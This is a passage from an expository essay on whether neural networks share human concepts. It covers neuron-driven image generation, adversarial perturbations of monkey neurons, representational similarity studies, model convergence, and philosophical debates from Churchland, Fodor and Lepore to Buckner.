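A second difficulty is that the neurons belonged to monkeys, but people judged the images. A monkey might have seen faces in them, since the most common description was "monkey". The ratings count against this, because people gave photographs of monkeys' faces at least 3 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for the evolved images. But how the images look to monkeys remains unknown. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* points out that it is unclear whether monkeys see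 faces in face-like objects. They tend to look at such objects, but also at small round things.

### The look comes from the generator

According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the generator can produce arbitrary patterns when given inputs its training didn't cover. A different generator, guided by the same neurons, might have produced recognisable objects.

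Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, tested this by running two searches on the same site at once. One used the XDream generator and the other used BigGAN, whose images nearly always show a whole object. For one site in the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the XDream search ended with a curved brown surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like animal on grass. The bird's neck had a similar curve, and the two images excited the site about equally. In the 61 sessions in this area where both searches succeeded, the final responses averaged 82 per cent of the session's maximum with either generator.

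The researchers conclude that these neurons respond to local features that can appear in very different pictures. To test this, they mapped which parts of the images best predicted the firing. Maps from two searches on the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with practically zero for maps from different sites. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, so much of what makes each image effective may still be unexplained.

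This result undermines any attempt to treat the evolved image as the neuron's prototype, because someone who saw only the BigGAN image would say that the site detects birds. Bardon's conclusion still holds, because finding non-face images that excite a neuron as strongly as faces do, even with only one generator, is enough to show that the neuron does not respond only to faces.

More realistic images don't solve this problem. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) used a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, to make images meant to activate particular regions of the human brain. For a region that responds to faces, these images scored higher than an earlier method's on an automatic measure of realism, but their predicted increase in activity was slightly smaller (0.89 standard deviations against 0.98). Both figures come from a model of the brain's responses, not from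 scans of people looking at the images.

### Small changes that alter a neuron's response

Neurons also share some of the sensitivity that makes ordinary networks easy to fool. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, looked for small changes to photographs that would greatly alter the firing at 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. They designed the changes using the gradients of a robust classifier adapted to predict the sites' responses. Each day they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, then retrained the classifier on the new recordings. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

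To compare neurons with network units, the researchers divided the largest change in response they could find by how much the response normally varies between photographs. On this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher, because the researchers had to design the image changes using an imperfect model of the neurons.

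The changes could override a site's apparent preference for a category. For each site, the researchers found the ImageNet classes that excited it most and least. With a change of average size 4.0, a photograph from the least effective class excited the site as much as the most effective class did. (Switching a single pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or 1.73.) At a size of 10, the altered photographs produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most effective class. The altered photographs usually didn't look like members of that class.

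The monkey only had to look at the screen, and nobody tested what it perceived, so these results don't show that it saw a different object. If a later stage of the brain averages 1,000 equally active neurons, doubling the response of one raises the average by only 0.1 per cent, although a change designed for one neuron may well affect others too. When people judged whether two briefly shown images were identical, they were right 51 per cent of the time for the smallest changes, with a size of 1, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

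Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why vision seems much more robust than its individual neurons. Either vision is less robust than we think, or the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. In Gaziv's experiment, people were harder to mislead than a robust network, which is some evidence that the whole visual system is more robust than its neurons. Either way, the sensitivity of single neurons is a poor guide to how easily one can change what the whole system recognises.

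### Averaging people's choices between noisy faces

Nobody can run XDream on a person's category of, say, trustworthy faces, because no electrode records it. Psychologists instead use a method called reverse correlation. They take an ordinary face, the base face, and make two versions of it, one with a pattern of random noise added and one with the same pattern subtracted. The participant picks the version that looks more trustworthy, then does the same with hundreds of other patterns. If nₜ is the pattern on trial t, and cₜ is +1 when the participant picks the added version and −1 otherwise, the result after T trials is

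base face + k · (1/T) · Σ cₜnₜ

Noise unrelated to the choices gradually cancels out. If the participant tends to pick faces with raised mouth corners, the average face will have raised mouth corners.

This can take many trials. Suppose the noise has N independent values, and a perfectly consistent participant always picks the version that better fits a fixed template. The expected correlation between the averaged noise and the template is then roughly

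0.80 / √(0.64 + N/T)

This gives only 0.18 with 500 trials and separate noise in each of 10,000 pixels. It gives 0.87 with 100 coarse patches, but the image then can't show detail finer than a patch. The choice of noise therefore acts as an image prior.

The base face is an even stronger prior. The result looks like a face because every image in the experiment was one, whereas XDream starts from textures and may never reach a face. Only the difference from the base face contains information about the participant. The experimenter also chooses the strength k, so the data don't determine whether the result should be a slightly friendlier face or a caricature. When the noise is faint, the average shows which small changes to the base face would most affect the participant's choices, so it resembles the first step of activation maximisation, while an evolved image comes from the end of a search.

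The average can also hide what a person expects. If eyebrows look sinister when they are either much higher or much lower than usual, the two versions in a pair look equally sinister, and the result shows ordinary eyebrows. Ponce and colleagues mention a similar problem with neurons in higher visual areas, where averaging the noise that makes them fire has not produced useful results because it can't capture such nonlinear responses. A clear average also doesn't show that the person stores a prototype, because someone who compares each face with a hundred remembered ones also makes choices that average into a single image.

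Despite these limits, reverse correlation allows a fairer comparison than placing a person's averaged face beside a network's optimised image. Researchers could give a network the same pairs of noisy faces, record which face in each pair gets the higher score, and average the chosen faces as they do for people. Both averages would then come from the same base face and type of noise, so these could not explain any difference between the averages beyond what random noise would produce.

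## Comparing the similarity judgments of people and models

Typicality ratings compare each member with its category. Researchers can also compare members with each other, by asking people whether a cat is more like a fox or an elephant and calculating a network's answer from its features. Psychologists have long used such judgments to map how people organise a set of things. A network whose map matches the human one may still not have the same categories.

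### Two tables of distances

Researchers can't directly match a network's feature values to a person's ratings, so representational similarity analysis compares only the distances between items. The researcher picks a set of items and, for each system, makes a table of the distance between every two items. These distances can be calculated from feature values for a network and taken from ratings of how different two items look for people. The researcher then calculates the correlation between the two tables, using each pair once. A high correlation means that items that are close together or far apart in one table tend to be so in the other.

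Suppose two systems compare a cat, a fox, a rhino and an elephant. The first uses only shape, reduced here to a bulk score of 1 for the cat, 2 for the fox, 7 for the rhino and 9 for the elephant. The second uses only texture, with scores of 1, 3, 8 and 11, in the same order, for how bare and wrinkled the skin is. In each system, the distance between two animals is the difference between their scores.

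| Pair | Distance by shape | Distance by texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, fox | 1 | 2 |
| Rhino, elephant | 2 | 3 |
| Fox, rhino | 5 | 5 |
| Cat, rhino | 6 | 7 |
| Fox, elephant | 7 | 8 |
| Cat, elephant | 8 | 10 |

The six pairs are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the two systems share no features. The orders match because the bulky animals in this set are also the ones with bare skin.

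A fifth picture shows a cat-shaped animal with elephant skin, which scores 1 for shape and 11 for texture. Its distance from the cat is 0 by shape and 10 by texture, while its distance from the elephant is 8 by shape and 0 by texture. Adding this picture lowers the rank correlation from 1 to −0.11, calculated over all ten pairs, and the two systems would presumably give it different names.

The example resembles a real difference, since vision networks rely on texture more than people do, as Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. Ordinary photographs rarely separate texture from shape, so people and a network could be using different features even when their judgments of those photographs correlate highly. Golan's group avoided this problem by choosing faces on which models disagree, but most of the studies below use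 ordinary objects.

### The right features in the wrong proportions

An early large comparison came from Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*. They collected six sets of 120 photographs, and more than 1,200 people rated how similar two photographs from the same set were, from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in a set got ten ratings. For the networks, the researchers took the feature values just before the class scores and calculated the similarity of images i and j as

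sᵢⱼ = Σₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i, adjusted so that every feature has the same average and spread. Two images count as similar if they tend to be high on the same features and low on the same features. The researchers then gave each feature a weight wₖ, chosen to fit the human ratings:

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

The table shows the percentage of variance in human ratings explained by the similarities from VGG, the best of the networks tested. The column for new photographs comes from a stricter test, in which no photograph in the test pairs was used to set the weights.

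| Photographs | Original features | Reweighted | Reweighted, new photographs | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
| Cars | 51 | 79 | 58 | 83 |
| Fruit | 27 | 53 | 36 | 57 |
| Furniture | 19 | 67 | 35 | 65 |
| Vegetables | 27 | 52 | 35 | 62 |
| Mixed | 37 | 72 | 54 | 70 |

When the researchers fitted one set of weights to all six sets together, the variance explained doubled from 30 to 60 per cent.

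The improvement is real but much smaller under the stricter test, at only 7 points for cars. Weights learned on one kind of object also transferred badly to others. Weights learned on fruit explained 12 per cent of the variance for furniture, less than the original features did. Peterson and colleagues report much better results, between 53 and 63 per cent, for weights learned on five sets and tested on the sixth. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest, because the one for fruit (63) is higher than both the result with weights learned on fruit itself (53) and the reliability of the ratings (57).

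A separate experiment provides better evidence that the weights capture something general. The researchers had a program sort new photographs into two, three or four groups, using either the original or the reweighted similarities, and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People more easily learned the groups based on the reweighted similarities. Reweighting the original features also corrected groupings that people wouldn't make, such as putting primates with four-legged animals.

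A good fit after reweighting shows that a network contains the information people use, but the relative weights of its features come from the human judgments. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, describe this as having "the right features in the wrong proportions". For example, a network might contain features for both bulk and skin, but with such large values for skin that skin dominates every distance. Increasing the weight on bulk would then produce a human-like similarity table.

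Storrs and colleagues measured how much training and reweighting each contribute to the match between neural networks and the brain. They compared nine networks with scans of activity in the inferior temporal cortex of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. Training the networks to recognise objects raised the share of explainable variance they accounted for by 57 per cent, and reweighting then raised it by another 124 per cent. After both steps, all nine designs did equally well, although they ranged from 8 to 201 layers. A good fit after reweighting is therefore poor evidence for any one design.

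### Picking the odd one out

Similarity depends on context, which a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't specify. In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two, so the third object provides a context for comparing any pair. A cat and a cushion go together if the third object is a tractor, but not if it is a lion. The largest collection of such judgments covers the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS database. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgments.

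The 1,854 objects can form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so even this collection covers less than half a per cent of them. Researchers predict the remaining judgments with an algorithm that gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero. It adjusts the lists until objects that people treat as similar have similar lists. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and people can often see what it stands for, such as being an animal or having a fine-grained pattern.

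Du and colleagues (2025) extended the method to two commercial models, the text model ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) summarise the results in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. The study used 4.7 million judgments, and the algorithm produced 66 dimensions each for people and the two models. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, and as a set they closely matched the human dimensions. They also matched activity patterns in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places.

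Both models are now out of date, but the result for ChatGPT-3.5 is still interesting because a text model can't see photographs. Much of how people group everyday objects must therefore be recoverable from what people write about them. This also limits what we can infer about perception from the match. A model could learn from text that lions and cats are both animals, and answer most triplets correctly, without being able to recognise a lion.

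Studdiford and colleagues looked for the design choices that make language models answer more like people. They asked 77 openly available models roughly 35,000 questions each, in the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?", covering 128 of the objects. From each model's answers they derived a list of 30 numbers for each object, then rotated, scaled and shifted these lists to fit the human ones as closely as possible. Models with extra training to follow instructions fitted significantly better, while the total number of parameters had little influence. One possible reason for the better fit is that models without this training are worse at answering questions, regardless of what they know about the objects. The tasks also differed, since the people judged photographs and the models got only names.

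Networks trained on photographs seem to group objects for different reasons than people do. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) derived the dimensions along which a small set of networks group objects. These were mostly visual properties rather than semantic ones such as being food. A network could therefore group lemons with bananas because both are yellow, while people group them because both are fruit. Their judgments would match in many comparisons, but could differ if the third object were a yellow toy car.

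Researchers can also train networks directly on human similarity judgments. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) further trained existing vision models to bring them closer to these judgments. Mahner and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with such training and found that it had improved predictions of people's odd-one-out choices, as expected from training with a similar aim. It had also improved predictions of recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, which it had not targeted. The training therefore seems to do more than teach a model to imitate answers, but any agreement with people after it is no longer evidence that networks develop human-like similarities on their own.

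### Do different models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models grow and improve, they represent things more like people do and more like each other, even if they have different designs and training data, and even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's view that a more fundamental reality lies behind the things we perceive. If the hypothesis were true, a match between a network and people would be less of a coincidence, because any system that learned enough about the world would end up with similar distances between things.

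In May 2026, Mahner and colleagues examined what vision models have in common. They ran 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects through 162 models, made a table of similarities for each model, and broke each table down into 50 dimensions. They then matched the dimensions of every pair of models as closely as possible, and gave each dimension a universality score for how closely it matched its partners in the other 161 models. A score of 0 means the dimension matches no better than chance, and a score near 1 means nearly every model has it.

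The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same model typically reached only 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64 per cent of the practical maximum. The researchers then showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. People found nothing recognisable in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. In 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or idea, and sometimes also a look.

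This is compatible with the earlier finding that visual properties dominate, because a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to a model's similarities. A model can share a dimension for animals with most other models and still have many dimensions of its own that are purely visual or make no sense to people.

Models with more universal dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 models. But the predictions themselves were weak. Using only the more universal half of a model's dimensions, the researchers predicted 42 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing. A model that knew the answer to 13 per cent of the triplets and guessed the rest would also score 42. (People disagree about some triplets too, so no model could get all of them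 right.)

A model's design, size and accuracy did not explain how universal its dimensions were. The researchers conclude that universality is a general property of learned visual representations. The universality could also come from the photographs, because most of these models learned from pictures that people took of things they cared about. Seven versions of CLIP trained on different data had very similar scores, but all seven had learned from images collected from the web. Scores differed more when the training data did. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of similar models trained on a variety of objects.

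Ramidi and Scharp make this point more generally. They accept that models trained on text, images and brain recordings share much of their structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, since people produced all the data here. Any of these would also make a network resemble us, which is enough for someone who wants to model human perception. But such a resemblance gives less reason to expect the network to agree with us about things that people rarely photograph or describe.

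In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the strong version of the hypothesis is false. They point out that a picture and its caption contain different information. The captions of two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, but a vision model gave the photographs a similarity of −0.06. For two city scenes, the photographs had a similarity of 0.96 and the captions 0.44. If such differences come from the data, larger models won't remove them.

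Over a large collection of captioned photographs, the typical gap between the similarity values of a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times the gap between two text models. This ratio is hard to interpret because the measure compares the similarity values themselves, not their pattern. If one model gives three pairs similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the two sets of values have a correlation of 1 but a gap of 0.6. By the same measure, the vision model was much further from the part of CLIP that processes pictures (10.9) than from the text model (3.3).

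Gideoni and colleagues also tested 15,455 analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. To solve this one, they subtracted the numbers for Paris from those for France, added those for London, and checked whether the UK was among the ten nearest concepts. For vision models, they averaged the numbers over several pictures of each concept. The method worked more than 75 per cent of the time for every text model and less than 45 per cent of the time for every vision model. The researchers suggest that countries and abstract ideas are hard to capture in pictures. The result is therefore evidence against complete convergence, but it provides little evidence about concepts such as dogs or chairs.

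### Translating without matching concepts

Even if one could translate perfectly between two models, their concepts might not match. In June 2026, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues tested this on three vision models in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, often called concepts. Translation works if one can describe a picture with the first model's entries and rebuild the second model's activations from that description. Concept consistency means that both models use the same entries for the same picture.

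A dictionary might have entries for horse shapes, stripes and zebras, with the zebra entry equal to the sum of the other two. If one model represents a photograph as "horse shape plus stripes" and the other represents it as "zebra", both descriptions produce the same activations. Translation is therefore perfect, even though the descriptions share no entries.

In the experiment, dictionaries trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation and only 0.22 on consistency. Those trained for consistency scored 0.60 on consistency and 0.14 on translation, no better than dictionaries trained for neither. Dictionaries trained for both scored 0.73 on translation and 0.62 on consistency. The researchers checked their scores against people's judgments. Participants saw the pictures that most activated an entry in one model, then chose which of two sets of pictures from another model matched them.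 The odds of picking the matching set were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned entries as for entries trained without any alignment.

Tables of distances can miss such differences too. If one model stores shape and texture, and another stores their sum and difference, every distance in the second model is √2 times as large as in the first. The tables then have a correlation of 1, although neither feature of one model corresponds to a single feature of the other.

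### Language models and shared meaning in the brain

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, also found that good predictions can come without matching structure. They recorded one person's brain activity while that person told eight stories, then recorded the brain activity of 22 people listening to recordings of the stories. Twenty other people rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as space, animacy (how alive something is) and emotion. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words. The researchers used the ratings to estimate how the speaker's brain responded to each dimension, then used these estimates to predict the listeners' brain activity.

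The models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as the human ratings did. But when the researchers compared how the ten dimensions related to one another across brain regions, the models differed from people, most on animacy, emotion and socialness. GPT-4 and its successors came closer to the human pattern than GPT-3.5 did, except on emotion, where the overlap was lowest.

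Hong and colleagues suggest that models trained on text lack the bodily and social experience behind these dimensions. That is plausible, but the study used the models' answers rather than their internal activations, so the differences may partly reflect how models use rating scales. Emotion was the only dimension rated from −6 to 6.

### The same output from different internals

Systems that behave similarly, or even identically, can also have very different internal representations, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning representational optimism in deep learning*.

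For example, two networks could store the earlier animal scores at different scales. Network A multiplies only the shape score by ten, and network B multiplies only the texture score by ten. A's last layer divides the stored shape score by ten and B's outputs it unchanged, so both networks output the original shape score for every picture. Inside A, the cat with elephant skin is at a distance of 10 from the cat and 80 from the elephant. Inside B, it is at a distance of 100 from the cat and 8 from the elephant. Someone who compared only the internal distances would conclude that B treats the animal as an elephant, but B gives it the same output as an ordinary cat.

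## Whether similar representations amount to a shared concept

Networks A and B store the same animal scores at different scales and produce matching outputs for every picture. Whether they have the same concept of a cat depends on what having a concept involves. Philosophers disagree about this, and in the 1990s some used neural networks as their main example. On a demanding view, two thinkers share a concept only if both apply it to the same things and it plays the same part in their reasoning and in the longer thoughts they build from it. On a looser view, they need only arrange things in similar ways.

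### From positions to distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended the relaxed view. He argued that a network's concepts are regions of its activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit in a layer, so each input corresponds to a point in it. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, illustrate the idea with a space divided into one partition per concept, each with a prototype at its centre. On this view, two people would have similar concepts of a dog if their dog regions lay in similar places.

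Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that positions can be compared only within a single space. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) quotes their argument that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties. Suppose dogs score 0.8 on the third dimension of both your space and mine. That makes our concepts similar only if the third dimension stands for the same property in both, such as furriness. The theory would then explain how we share the concept of a dog by assuming that we already share the concept of fur.

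Churchland's answer, published in 1998, no longer relied on labelled dimensions. He wrote that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment (quoted in Shea, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, 2003). Churchland's *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?* (2007) compares this to a road map. What a town's dot represents depends on its distances from everything else on the map. Its grid reference doesn't matter, since the printer could have rotated the roads by 45 degrees without changing what the dot represents.

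Distances do avoid the original objection. If dogs are at (0, 0) and wolves at (3, 4), they are 5 apart. Rotating the space so that wolves are at (5, 0) changes both of their coordinates but not the distance. Distances in two spaces can therefore be compared without knowing what the axes stand for, even if the spaces have different numbers of axes.

### Colour networks with different senses

Laakso and Cottrell wanted to show that different networks end up with similar distances. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and gave them the samples in four codings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three codings used measurements of the light each sample reflects. One used twelve numbers between 0 and 1, another wrote the same numbers in binary, and the third spread each number over five units. The fourth coding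 gave only the sample's place in a list from 001 to 627, but the list was sorted by colour, so a network could still learn the task from it.

The researchers then compared networks by correlating the distances between samples in their hidden layers, which lie between input and output. Correlations were above 0.87 for networks with the same coding but different random starting weights, and all above 0.8 across the three codings based on light. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but the others still had an average correlation of 0.93 when they shared a coding. According to Shea, a longer version of the study, published in 2000, compared the rank order of the distances and again found close matches.

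Laakso and Cottrell conclude that their measure is the criterion of similar content that Fodor and Lepore had asked for. Their experiments show that it can compare networks of different sizes. The evidence is less convincing for networks with different senses, because the three light codings were already similar before any training, with correlations between about 0.6 and nearly 1. Only the list coding was truly different. In the second experiment, networks that used it had a correlation of about 0.3 with networks that used light. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely reason for the low correlation.

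Shared labels can also produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose two networks each represent five colours, with all samples of a colour at one point. In each network, nine of the ten pairs of colours are 1 apart and the tenth is 1.63 apart, which is possible in three dimensions. The tenth pair, the most different colours, is red and blue in one network but yellow and purple in the other. The correlation over all pairs of samples is still about 0.85, because most of it comes from keeping the five colours separate. But the low figure of 0.3 shows that shared labels don't guarantee a close match. Shea also cites work in which networks trained on the same task developed quite different arrangements.

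### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that Churchland has answered a different question. They had asked about dimensions that are properties, such as colour or weight, whereas the dimensions of a neural space are neurons. They find it interesting that brain states can be matched across brains of different sizes, but say this does not yet show that matched states have the same content.

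They also ask us to suppose that my space has three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. Yours has the same three and a fourth for how alive things are, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. Our concepts of a rock match on the three shared dimensions, but it would be odd to call them similar. This is a good objection to comparing only the part of your space that corresponds to mine, which is how they read one of Churchland's remarks. It doesn't work against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the dimensions of each space. Rocks would be closer to animals and further from bricks in your space than in mine, so the correlation would fall.

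Distances alone can't determine what any point stands for. If dogs, wolves, lions and cats are the corners of a rectangle, in that order, with dogs closer to wolves than to cats, then swapping dogs with cats and wolves with lions leaves every distance the same. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by matching points that the same colour sample had produced, so they relied on a causal link to the world to decide which points to compare. Churchland's 1998 view includes such links too. But Fodor and Lepore ask why, if causes can fix the content of some representations, they shouldn't fix the content of all of them and make the distances unnecessary. That question is harder to answer.

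Churchland replies that a purely causal theory can't explain lasting mistakes. If a concept means whatever regularly triggers it, then people who regularly respond to the wrong thing aren't wrong, because their concept means that thing. He thinks the surrounding map sets the standard for whether a response is an error. His example is people who believe that the Earth stands still and therefore see the setting sun as moving downwards.

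Shea separates the roles of distances and causes, which seems the most promising way to settle this part of the dispute. Distances determine which activations count as the same representation, since nearby points form a cluster. What the cluster represents depends on the network's task and on which properties of the samples matter for it. A difference in the number of neurons is then not a problem, because networks of different sizes can form the same clusters. But Shea points out that Laakso and Cottrell's test compares whole layers, not single clusters, so two networks could match well overall and still represent purple differently. He also says that his theory doesn't extend to human concepts.

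Fodor and Lepore's other argument is that similar content wouldn't be good enough even if one could measure it. Being in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but people who want one don't usually want the other. Similarity also isn't transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions. Unlike identical things, similar things may match only in some respects, and those may not be the ones that matter.

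This argument is right about logic, which needs terms to keep exactly the same meaning, but it is less convincing about predicting what people do. If our concepts of a diamond differ only for a few odd stones, I can predict most of what you will do with diamonds. How much similarity is enough, and in which respects, depends on what is being predicted, and a single correlation doesn't contain that information.

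### Odd numbers

If people and a network agree about which dogs are typical, that provides even less information about whether they share a concept than a match between whole arrangements of concepts does. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed why by asking people to rate odd numbers on a seven-point scale like the one Rosch had used for birds. People rated 3 as a very good odd number (1.6) and 447 as a much worse one (3.7). Yet every whole number is either odd or not, and even people who said that oddness has no degrees gave graded ratings.

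One of the lists ranked odd numbers from best to worst example as 3, 7, 23, 57, 501, 447. The first three are prime and the last three are not. Someone who thought "odd" meant "prime" could easily produce the same ranking, but would deny that 447 is odd. So a person can agree perfectly with others about typicality and still have the wrong concept.

Defenders of prototypes can fairly reply that "dog" is not like "odd number", because few people could define a dog. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for prototypes in everyday concepts, but it does show that graded ratings are weak evidence of a graded concept. Shea adds that networks can produce some typicality effects without any stored prototype.

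### Pet fish

People can combine concepts without limit, and prototypes don't seem to combine in the same way. Osherson and Smith (1981) made this objection using the example of a guppy, which is a poor example of a pet, since typical pets are furry, and a mediocre example of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Suppose a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.95 as a pet fish on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard rule for combining graded categories takes the lower of the first two scores, which is 0.3. Averaging them gives 0.4, and no other rule that stays between those two scores can reach 0.95.

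Fodor and Lepore made this into a general argument in 1996. Anyone who understands "pet" and "fish" can understand "pet fish", and knows that every pet fish is a fish. But someone could know both prototypes without knowing that a typical pet fish is small and colourful and lives in a bowl. If concepts combine and prototypes don't, concepts are not prototypes. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, count this among Fodor's well-known complaints.

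The psychologist James Hampton replied that the combination rules in the example are too crude. On his account, people merge the attributes of the two concepts instead of their scores. They keep the attributes that matter most to either concept, such as having gills, and drop those that clash, such as fur. They then add what they know from actual pet fish, such as that they live in bowls. Hampton also found that people don't combine categories as logic requires. Some people who deny that chess is a sport accept that it is a sport that is also a game.

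Hampton's account explains well how people judge the typicality of pet fish. But as Fodor and Lepore had said, people learn that pet fish live in bowls from experience with pet fish, not from the prototypes for "pet" and "fish". Hampton's chess result weakens their assumption that human concepts always combine strictly, so a network shouldn't have to combine concepts more strictly than people do. Even so, a network with human-like prototypes for "pet" and "fish" could still lack a human-like category of pet fish.

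### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Some philosophers think that a concept's reference, the things it applies to, is determined entirely outside the head. Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had the same prototype for both, a large deciduous tree, but he still had two concepts. When he said "elm" he meant elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can tell them apart.

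Tyler Burge described the opposite case in 1979. A patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis only affects joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge takes this to show that the patient had the ordinary concept of arthritis all along, as the doctor did, but held a false belief about what it covers. If the patient had meant something else by the word, he would have had nothing to correct.

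Shea holds that a trained network's outputs represent whatever its makers trained it to detect. On that view, a classifier's "dog" output represents dogs even if the classifier also accepts static, just as "arthritis" still means arthritis when someone misapplies the word. Accepting the strange images would then be a mistake about dogs rather than evidence that the network has a different concept. But the patient accepts the correction because he means to use the word as doctors do. A fixed classifier has no such intention, although its makers can retrain it. Knowing that the output refers to dogs also does little to help a psychologist predict which pictures the network will accept.

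### How much people differ from one another

All these conditions may be too strict, since people who communicate without difficulty don't seem to have identical concepts either. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to measure how much people's concepts differ. They assigned each of 1,799 Americans an animal or a politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases.

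The researchers then used a statistical model to group people whose answers were similar, allowing for inconsistency in their answers. With about a hundred people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of being in the same group for animals, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for politicians. People were mostly unaware of these differences, and expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even about answers that almost nobody else gave.

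A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet have measurably different concepts from ours, even of common animals.

The conclusion depends on the disputed inference from similarity judgments to concepts. Two people who disagree about whether a seal is graceful may pick out the same animals as seals. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that such people might also mean different things by "graceful". Fodor and Lepore could therefore say that the participants have different beliefs about seals but can talk to each other because they share the concept of a seal.

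But the study is a problem for the argument that networks don't share our concepts because their similarity judgments differ from ours. By that standard, many people don't share the concept of a finch with one another. It is more reasonable to require that a network differ from people no more than people differ from one another. This standard fits Churchland's view well, because similarity comes in degrees.

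### Abstraction and artefacts

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who works on deep learning, argues in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) that networks solve an old problem about how anyone gets from particular examples to a general idea. John Locke thought the general idea of a triangle had to cover both triangles with equal sides and triangles with unequal ones, and later critics replied that nobody can picture such a thing. Buckner thinks image networks show how a system can have a general category without a general picture. After a network's filters detect a feature, such as a corner, another operation keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so small differences in position no longer matter. After many repetitions of these two steps, very different triangles end up close together in the network's representational space, and the category is the region that contains them.

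This is a plausible account of how networks form general categories instead of only storing pictures. It doesn't show that the networks' categories match human ones, since the same operations could produce a region that contains every triangle and also many images of random noise.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner doubts that a network is always making a mistake when it responds to a pattern people can't see, because some of these patterns help it classify new photographs correctly. He compares them to artefacts in scientific instruments, which are effects of how the instrument processes a signal. The change in pitch of a passing siren misleads people who think the siren itself has changed, but people who understand the effect can use it to measure speed. Similarly, a pattern people can't see could be real and informative.

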